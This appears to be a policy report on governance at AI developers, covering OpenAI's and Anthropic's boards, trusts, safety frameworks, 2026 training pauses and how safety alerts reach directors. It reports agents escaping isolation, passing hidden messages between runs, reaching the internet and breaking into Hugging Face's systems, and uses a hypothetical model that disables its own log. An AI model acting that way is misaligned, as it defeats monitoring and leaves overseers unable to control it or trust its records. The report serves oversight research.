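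Outsiders can do little to help them. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and rated OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it found no public evidence of a breach. For instance, the group could not confirm that the committee still had its contractual right to approve certain actions, although Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays. The yearly report that OpenAI must publish on its progress towards the mission could fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI writes that report itself.

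The foundation's own leaders may also see overseeing the corporation as secondary. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the foundation had staff for safety research, so he may have meant only that it runs no laboratory. But by September the foundation had hired people to make grants and apparently nobody to help supervise the corporation, and it had no chief executive.

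The terms of the agreement could change. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public by 2027. The attorneys general could refuse, but both are elected, and their successors may care less about an agreement they did not make.

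### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic separated the people who appoint directors from the directors themselves. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who hold no equity in the company, and it owns a single "Class T" share. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this class of stock would let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They now elect four of seven. The share pays no dividends and carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally, so the trust governs mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval for certain risk reports.

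The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees as of late October 2026: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January, was no longer listed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with that background may be well able to judge whether a director is honest and diligent, but they will find it harder to judge whether the director has understood a safety case.

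Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing changed who elects the other three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier arrangement, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the new one. Stokel-Walker reported the same basic division of power as the filing on the day of the listing.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them under the October filing |
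|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust, though one seat can go to an employee vote |
| 2 | Holders of common shares | Shareholders with votes, of which the founders' company has 50.1% |
| 1 | Investors holding voting preferred shares | Shareholders with votes, of which the founders' company has 50.1% |

Investors thus lost a seat they alone had filled. The founders' company gained enough votes to decide all three elections on its own.

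The possible employee vote listed in the table is an important limit on the trust's power over the board. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on TechCrunch's reporting, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders. If those two groups of directors disagreed, the designated director would have the deciding vote.

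Anthropic's management is represented on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. She therefore helps decide whether to contest the trust's choice.

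There is a reasonable argument for giving employees a vote on the directors a trust appoints. Without that check, as few as three or four unelected people could replace a majority of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and shareholders could do nothing if the trustees made a foolish or self-interested choice. Employees know the company well, and many joined because of its stated purpose. But most employees' wealth probably depends on the share price, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. A trust could not count on employees to approve a director who was likely to slow the company down.

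Even an empty seat can deprive the trust of its majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by the end of October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. loops points out that, under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke a tie. For those five months, he could have won any vote that divided the board along those lines.

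The founders' control comes from another single share, "Class F", which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it, and a majority of them, four people, decides how to vote. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split the same way as the public's. By Lichtenberg's figures, the co-founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which they can do without losing the Class F vote. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If the majority rule still applied when only three were left, two people could cast most of the votes.

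The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. People who buy shares now don't get to approve it, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

When the founders' share lapses, the trust will keep its majority, and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. KSL compares the staggered terms to US Senate elections and notes that companies once favoured them as a defence against hostile takeovers. A new controlling shareholder would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors the trust doesn't choose.

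#### Who can change or enforce the trust

A trust that others can abolish at will offers little protection, and accounts of who can do this differ. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because it gave investors a "kill switch". But loops found no such switch in the company's certificate of incorporation, which allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret. After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the power to overrule the trust belongs to the founders and employees together, not to investors as the paper had argued.

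Anthropic published the trust agreement with the October filing. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and they must stay above 10% until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the listing, a tenth of the company would cost about $150 billion, though the actual threshold would be somewhat lower because non-voting shares don't count. Someone who bought shares on the first day of trading could not qualify before November 2027.

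The voting trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, which helps when one of them wrongs another. For example, the trustees could sue if the founders blocked a valid appointment. But if the trustees became too close to management and stopped exercising independent judgement, the founders and the company would have little reason to complain. Members of the public harmed as a result would have no right to enforce the agreement. OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage here, because two public officials can act even when everyone inside the company is content.

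Anthropic's directors also face a less strict rule than OpenAI's about what to put first. They have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, and the company's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no rule that excludes profit from safety decisions. A director who voted for Larkfield's release partly because of the revenue could defend that choice under Anthropic's rule, provided they had weighed the other interests too, but not under OpenAI's. Anthropic relies more on having the right people balance these interests, while OpenAI relies more on telling much the same people to disregard profit in safety decisions.

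### Developers with a controlling founder or parent

Other leading developers do not try to separate control from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can therefore choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. Since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

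Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its leaders answer to a parent company whose main business is advertising. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's board can stop an AI model, but it also oversees a search engine, a video service and a cloud business. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a superior with so much to oversee will learn little about any one business.

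A controlling founder who cares about safety can delay a release without persuading anyone. Zuckerberg, for example, need not fear that investors will dismiss him for a bad quarter. But nobody inside the company can remove such a founder for taking a risk that endangers other people. At Anthropic, the founders need four of seven votes among themselves, and a trust can appoint directors they didn't choose. They are therefore more constrained than a controlling founder, even if the trust's majority is thinner than it first appears.

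### Is insulation from shareholders a good thing?

Investors in AI developers have paid for rapid growth. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Shareholders who ran out of patience with an ordinary company could elect directors who promised earlier releases, but at Anthropic they can only sell their shares.

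Investors may not lose money by having unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This is evidence against the idea that investors always need equal votes to do well. It doesn't show that unequal votes cause good results, because founders of promising companies are better placed to demand extra votes. Shareholder returns also don't measure harm to anyone else.

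But people without votes can also put financial pressure on a board. Nobody could vote out OpenAI's directors in November 2023, yet they gave way in four days. Their opponents controlled the staff and computing power that the company couldn't do without. Anthropic is exposed in a similar way. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. It will have to earn the rest from customers or raise it from lenders, and both can refuse. A falling share price would also make it harder to keep employees whom it pays partly in shares.

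Defenders of insulation can accept all this and still favour it, because a board under pressure from staff, suppliers and customers can resist more easily if shareholders can't dismiss it as well. The directors in 2023 also made avoidable mistakes, since they had prepared neither a public case nor a lasting successor. If they had shown staff specific evidence and introduced a respected replacement on the same day, more people might have stayed, though nobody can know how many.

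A more basic objection is that insulated bodies answer to very few people. Anthropic's trustees choose the next trustees, and the public does not vote for the directors of OpenAI's foundation. A group that selects its own successors tends to pick like-minded people. Even when its members act in good faith, they may come to mistake their own opinions for the interests of humanity, or gradually side with management, which supplies their information and invites them to speak at events.

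Ordinary shareholders would not obviously do better than trustees who choose their own successors. Someone in Ohio whose hospital suffers a cyberattack by an AI agent has no more say in a vote of pension funds than in a vote of trustees. Pension funds have a duty to their own members, who want returns. Self-selection is also useful because an electorate that wanted higher profits would soon choose trustees who agreed. Trustees' one-year terms at least give their colleagues a regular chance to drop someone who has stopped doing the job.

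The objection is stronger when outsiders can't see what the insulated body does. Anthropic kept its trust agreement private for about three years, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque in October 2026. Customers and governments had to take the trust's independence largely on faith. Now that the agreement is public, they can examine the trust's rules but not its deliberations. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI can examine more of its internal workings. Their power to do so is probably the best existing answer to the charge that nobody watches the people in charge, but it depends on two state offices having the time and technical help to use it.

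Insulation also protects whoever is in control, however much they later change. Anthropic describes its co-founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their record may support that. The same share would still protect them if commercial success changed their minds, or if they sincerely concluded that safety required racing ahead. The trust is the safeguard against this, which is why the terms of its fourth seat matter so much. A founder might reply that it is just as possible for trustees with little technical knowledge to force the company into a mistake. Requiring the founders, the trust and sometimes the employees to agree reduces both dangers but makes it harder to remove a director quickly.

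Sharma suggests that directors test their board's independence before a launch by asking the chief financial officer how a 90-day delay would affect the company. The officer would work out which computing bills would continue, which promises to customers the company would break, and what would happen to its cash and to executives' pay. If the company could not survive the delay, secure seats will give the directors little independence.

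## Who approves training, internal use and release

Even if a company could survive a 90-day delay, someone has to order it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that decision falls first to the chief executive. Staff assemble the evidence, colleagues give an opinion, and directors can intervene if they hear of the problem in time. The companies differ mainly in when a decision must go beyond the executives and how much of the procedure they have written down.

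### How a model gets through OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before a release, staff run automated tests whose warning scores they set in advance. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level in any of the three areas. If the evidence is insufficient, it can ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial or tests by outside experts.

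For a model at either level, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, such as offering the model to fewer customers. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

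Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who often recommended delay might not be reappointed. If leadership overrules the group, OpenAI still has a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation.

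The group has more power over questions that come earlier. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and form the basis for the tests. In doubtful cases, it also decides whether the framework applies to a model, and a model outside the framework is exempt from every later step.

Suppose Larkfield used this procedure for its model that switches off its log in one of every 200 long coding sessions. If the model were below "High" in all three areas, Larkfield would need no Safeguards Report, and the advisory group might never learn of the fault. If it were "High" in cyberattacks, the report would have to explain what would stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative. One acceptable answer is that people and other AI systems oversee everything the model does. OpenAI's example of such a safeguard is a log that nobody can edit. The missing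 entries would undermine that answer, and the group could ask for a fix, but Larkfield's chief executive could still release the model on the ninth day.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so customers may learn why leadership approved a model but not that its advisers had wanted to wait.

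### The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay

The *Preparedness Framework* gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility" into this process. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one, but decisions do not need prior approval from either.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the committee more power than that. It can require safeguards on its own authority, including halting a release, and it is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework, which predates the restructuring, mentions neither power. The framework also refers to a single board, although OpenAI now has two, so it is unclear which one may reverse the chief executive's decisions. Both the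 contract and the resolution that defines the committee's authority are still secret.

These differences would matter most when a release is rushed. If the committee can only reverse decisions, Larkfield's release goes ahead on the ninth day unless a member hears about the log and objects. If the release needs the committee's approval, it waits until the members have met. OpenAI has described its arrangements both ways.

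The best evidence of how the committee behaves comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and had many other times held up a release by asking for more data before its final review. He said management had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is evidence that the committee has influence, but nobody has said publicly which models it delayed, for how long, or what worried it. Kolter also described requests, and management agreed to each one, so the testimony cannot show what would have happened if the chief executive had refused. The informal delays may be more encouraging, because they suggest that at least some releases wait for the committee's review even though the framework doesn't require them to. The committee also learns something when it delays a release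 by asking questions.

The committee's part-time directors apparently had no staff of their own as of September 2026. They can ask for more data, but they probably need OpenAI's employees to explain what the data mean.

### Training and internal use

OpenAI's strictest written rule concerns training. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework also covers some internal use. An agent that substantially advances the state of the art goes through the same review as a public release, even if only staff will use it. If a model is rated "High" for cyberattack capability, OpenAI must also have protections against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally at large scale.

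In August 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a duty to stop work without waiting for leadership. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore expected to pause if they are still unsure, whereas a run usually continues until someone proves that it is dangerous.

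The first known test of this rule came on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Someone began looking into the alert within minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours. If the alert counted as one of the most serious, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allows. A deadline may be of little use when the people on duty aren't sure what they are looking at or fear ruining an expensive run.

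The structured safety documentation that OpenAI called for on 28 September would add a check before any alarm is raised. A researcher who wanted to continue a run would have to make a case for it, which is a heavier burden than waiting to see whether anyone objects. The guidelines for this documentation cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour. They were a first version, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

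In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave well.

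Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. Staff use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more safety tests, including tests by outsiders for its most capable models.

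The November rules treat internal use as a separate decision with its own evidence, which the *Preparedness Framework* does only in part. They are vaguer about who is responsible for the decisions. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. A model could apparently pass from research to internal use without the advisory group checking it.

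### The framework with legal force

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it fails to follow this framework. The *Preparedness Framework* remains company policy. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

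OpenAI's newer framework omits much of what the older one promises about decisions. Not For Private Gain, which considers the newer framework "watered-down", lists four gaps. The newer framework does not require OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions, whereas the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. The Safety Advisory Group no longer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newer framework also applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only for some risks of a model evading oversight.

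The criticism is fair about procedure, but the newer framework covers more kinds of harm. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of casualties. It adds manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model as dangers. It also forbids OpenAI to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and requires a written justification that includes the conditions under which the judgement would no longer hold.

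If OpenAI kept training a model at the Critical level without specifying any new safeguards, it would break the *Preparedness Framework* but not clearly break the framework that California can enforce, even though the two describe the most dangerous level of cyberattack capability in almost the same words. If OpenAI released a model after concluding that the risk was unacceptable, it would break both.

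The newer framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees these risks for European purposes, adding a third board to the two in America. The framework refers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release, and that appendix gives the chief executive the final decision. It is unclear whether the reference would allow California to penalise OpenAI for violating the appendix.

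### Anthropic's two signatures

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They rely on a risk report in which staff assess the dangers from the company's models and the measures against them. Requiring the officer's approval is useful if the officer is willing to refuse the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took the post in 2024. While a co-founder holds the post, both approvals come from that group.

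When the case for going ahead rests on a comparison with other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. Suppose attackers using competitors' models already have a 10% chance of disabling a power grid in the coming year, and Larkfield's release would raise it to 10.5%. Larkfield could argue that its release adds only half a percentage point. But if the competitors withdrew their models, Larkfield's model might create most of that 10% risk by itself. Every developer can make the same argument as long as the others carry on, so they can all approve their own releases even when nobody would accept the resulting risk from a single company.

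That is a good reason to ask for consent from people outside management. The trustees own no shares, and they can ask whether the competitors' models are as dangerous as Anthropic's staff believe. The policy has involved them before. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 policies, lists escalation of high-risk cases to the board and the trust.

The weak point is that executives influence which argument a risk report makes. The two executives can decide alone if the report concludes that a model is safe enough in itself. They need two more approvals if it concludes that the model is dangerous but makes little difference. A chief executive who is short of time therefore has a reason to prefer the first conclusion, and the staff who write the report will know that.

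OpenAI allows a similar comparison on different terms. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions don't include board approval. Larkfield's chief executive would therefore have to prove more under OpenAI's rule than under Anthropic's, but persuade fewer people.

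### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses committees for these decisions. Its 2025 framework required a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning a test result that suggested a dangerous capability was close. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the plan, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The rule joins these examples with "and/or", so the company can choose which of them review a plan. By September 2025, the framework also called for such a body to accept a safety case before general release, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

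Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gave the final decision on release to executive officers or their delegates. Staff had to argue that they had reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Meta's framework of the same month left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk, and not to release one that reached "high", until it had reduced the risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", people responsible for a particular danger such as cyberattacks, but did not name anyone who had to approve a release.

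The table covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules and the other companies' 2025 frameworks. "Not stated" means the rules name nobody for that role. Company law lets any board overrule its executives, so the table lists only powers that the safety rules or related agreements mention.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training a model that may be dangerous | Decides: chief executive or delegate. Can halt: board; staff on duty, after a serious alert | Decides: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Can halt: board or trust, if the case rests on comparison with other developers | Decides: a council approves the response plan. Can halt: not stated | Decides: not stated. Can halt: not stated |
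| Begin wide internal use | Decides: chief executive or delegate, for major new agents. Can halt: board; committee's power unclear | As for training | Decides: a governance body, for some models. Can halt: not stated | Decides: not stated. Can halt: not stated |
| Release to the public | Decides: chief executive or delegate. Can halt: Safety and Security Committee or board | As for training | Decides: a governance body. Can halt: not stated | Decides: executive officers or delegates. Can halt: not stated | Decides: leadership team. Can halt: not stated | Decides: not stated. Can halt: not stated |

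The companies are most specific about release, which comes last. Microsoft and Meta both promised to stop development in some circumstances but didn't name the person who would give the order. Such a promise is hard to keep under pressure, because an engineer who believes those circumstances have arisen doesn't know whom to tell, and each executive can assume the decision is someone else's.

### The pauses and the withheld release of 2026

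OpenAI stopped some of its most important work several times in 2026, and it has said much more about why than about who ordered the stops.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have Critical cyberattack capability. On 18 August, it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra's other training and evaluation jobs were also waiting for better security.

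Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety. According to Fortune, the framework had committed OpenAI to do so at the Critical level, so in one sense the rule worked as intended. OpenAI's announcement refers to the company only as "we", so it does not identify who decided. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. It is not public whether the board's committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

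The end of the pause is harder to reconcile with the rule. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. By then OpenAI had introduced stronger isolation and monitoring, and it may have judged that these met a Critical standard. It had not added such a standard to its framework, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

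The September pause was broader. After the agent in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent barriers. 日本時事新聞 attributes the decision to the company and names no individual. The agent had found only a limited way onto the network, so stopping all of the most capable models for eleven days suggests that someone senior was willing to delay work as a precaution, or that OpenAI could not be sure the fault was confined to one run.

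OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't establish who made it. The head of safety may have recommended it and the chief executive agreed, as the framework provides, or the committee may have given its view first. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

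These decisions cost money. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that cared only about speed would probably not have accepted the expense and delay. But in every case, the people responsible for the work may have chosen to stop it themselves. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a committee wanted to stop and the chief executive wanted to continue.

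Anthropic announced no comparable pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That argument is weaker because, as Not For Private Gain notes, models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in environments that were not sealed off. Those incidents seem to have been less serious than OpenAI's, so a shorter pause or none may have been reasonable. Without a published account of who considered the question at Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether the company decided against a pause or never considered one.

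### When the people who decide also write the rules

The executives who apply a safety framework usually also control its wording. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes recommendations, but leadership decides. Executives who want to release a model can therefore change the standard it has to meet.

Critics' clearest example is the rule about Critical models. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls the condition for resuming work "completely circular". OpenAI must stop until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the result, but even if it followed the procedure, the public would learn nothing, because OpenAI has not published the standard. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra when it needed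 them. On a literal reading, OpenAI may have kept its promise, since the framework doesn't require anyone outside management to approve the new standard and doesn't say where the standard must appear.

One practical argument for letting a developer write its own rules is that its staff know most about what the models can do and learn of new dangers first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its monitoring did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring requirement within weeks, and a regulator would have needed much longer. Axios reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. If a company had to follow every word of such a document, it could end up protecting against the wrong threats.

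That case supports letting staff draft the rules and executives tighten them immediately, but not letting executives loosen a rule while a model is waiting for approval under it. If Larkfield's chief executive could raise the acceptable rate of log failures to one session in 100, the fault would disappear from the report without anyone repairing the model. A board could guard against this by requiring its consent to any weaker standard, or by applying the weaker standard only to later models.

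OpenAI's legally enforceable framework places some checks on changes to its own terms. The legal department oversees changes, and the company presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight". The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The committee can object, but the changes don't require its consent, and OpenAI could approve a model under the new wording before the public sees it.

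Anthropic's 2025 policy set a stronger rule on paper, requiring the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. In February 2026, the company nevertheless replaced it with a policy that dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. It reasoned that a pause by one developer would achieve little while others continued. That may be right, but the board and the trust must now approve this kind of comparison with other developers when it appears in a risk report, so Anthropic evidently recognises that executives shouldn't rely on it without outside approval. A board can agree to a weaker rule for good or bad reasons, and its consent protects the public only if the directors understand what they are giving up.

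*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* proposes that developers publish their criteria before they decide whether a model meets them. This would make later changes visible and let outside researchers object before the decision, though a company could still choose lenient criteria. A developer would have to keep private any details of its security controls that would help attackers. It could still publish the test a safeguard has to pass, for example that an agent trying to reach the internet must fail in all of 10,000 attempts. The committee that can halt the run would receive the full criteria, including the private details.

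## How safety information reaches the board

A committee that can halt a training run needs to learn of a problem before the run ends. At a large developer, the news usually passes through several groups first. Monitoring software raises an alert, staff on call decide whether it is serious, a safety team works out what it means, and executives decide what to tell the board's committee, which briefs the full board. Each group shortens its account because it can't pass on everything it knows.

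Suppose the software at Larkfield raises 3,000 alerts in three months. Staff on call look closely at 300, the safety team writes up 20, the chief executive reports three to the committee, and its chair mentions one to the full board. If everyone passes on the most serious cases, the directors hear what they need to. But the staff on call may never report a serious fault that looks trivial at first, and then nobody above them will know to ask about it.

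### What gets lost at each step

Monitoring software covers only the systems connected to it and may miss behaviour that nobody expected. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own models' evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the search found three cases of unauthorised access by the models, and later a fourth. The records already existed, but apparently nobody had searched them for such cases, so Anthropic's executives had none to report to the board.

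The person on call has little time, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. At Larkfield, an engineer sees a gap in the model's log, restarts the logging software and closes the alert as a bug. Anyone who later searches the records finds a fixed bug. The next team up receives that label without the details in the original entry that might contradict it.

A safety team will normally want to reproduce a finding before alarming anyone. This is sensible, since people stop listening to a team that raises false alarms, but it may take two weeks, during which the executives hear nothing. In the summary the team then writes, "The model switches off its log in one of every 200 long sessions" becomes "rare logging failures", which is accurate but omits that the model caused them.

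Executives usually present a fault to the committee with a planned repair and a date, so the directors discuss the repair instead of asking whether to stop. Executives may also withhold information on purpose, because a strict board could use it to take control of the decision.

The committee and the full board receive most safety information on a schedule. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* promised both bodies regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release. It also promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, and the full board periodic briefings. These arrangements suit a planned release, for which staff write an assessment anyway. When something goes wrong during an internal test, the directors may get no report unless someone decides to write one.

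### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around limits meant to isolate them, exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face and other outside services. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the decision of 27 June, and Not For Private Gain gives the date evaluations resumed. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 17 July.

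| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another | Nobody is known to have noticed that day |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw this and some of the messages, but the company did not yet understand what they meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff on call traced it to agents in the evaluation and decided that the evaluation could continue |
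| 4–5 July | Agents' activity put an internal service out of action, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The leaders of the response knew about the outage, but not about the message board or why it mattered |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | It is not public who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | The public knew of the attack, but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
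| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data | OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible |
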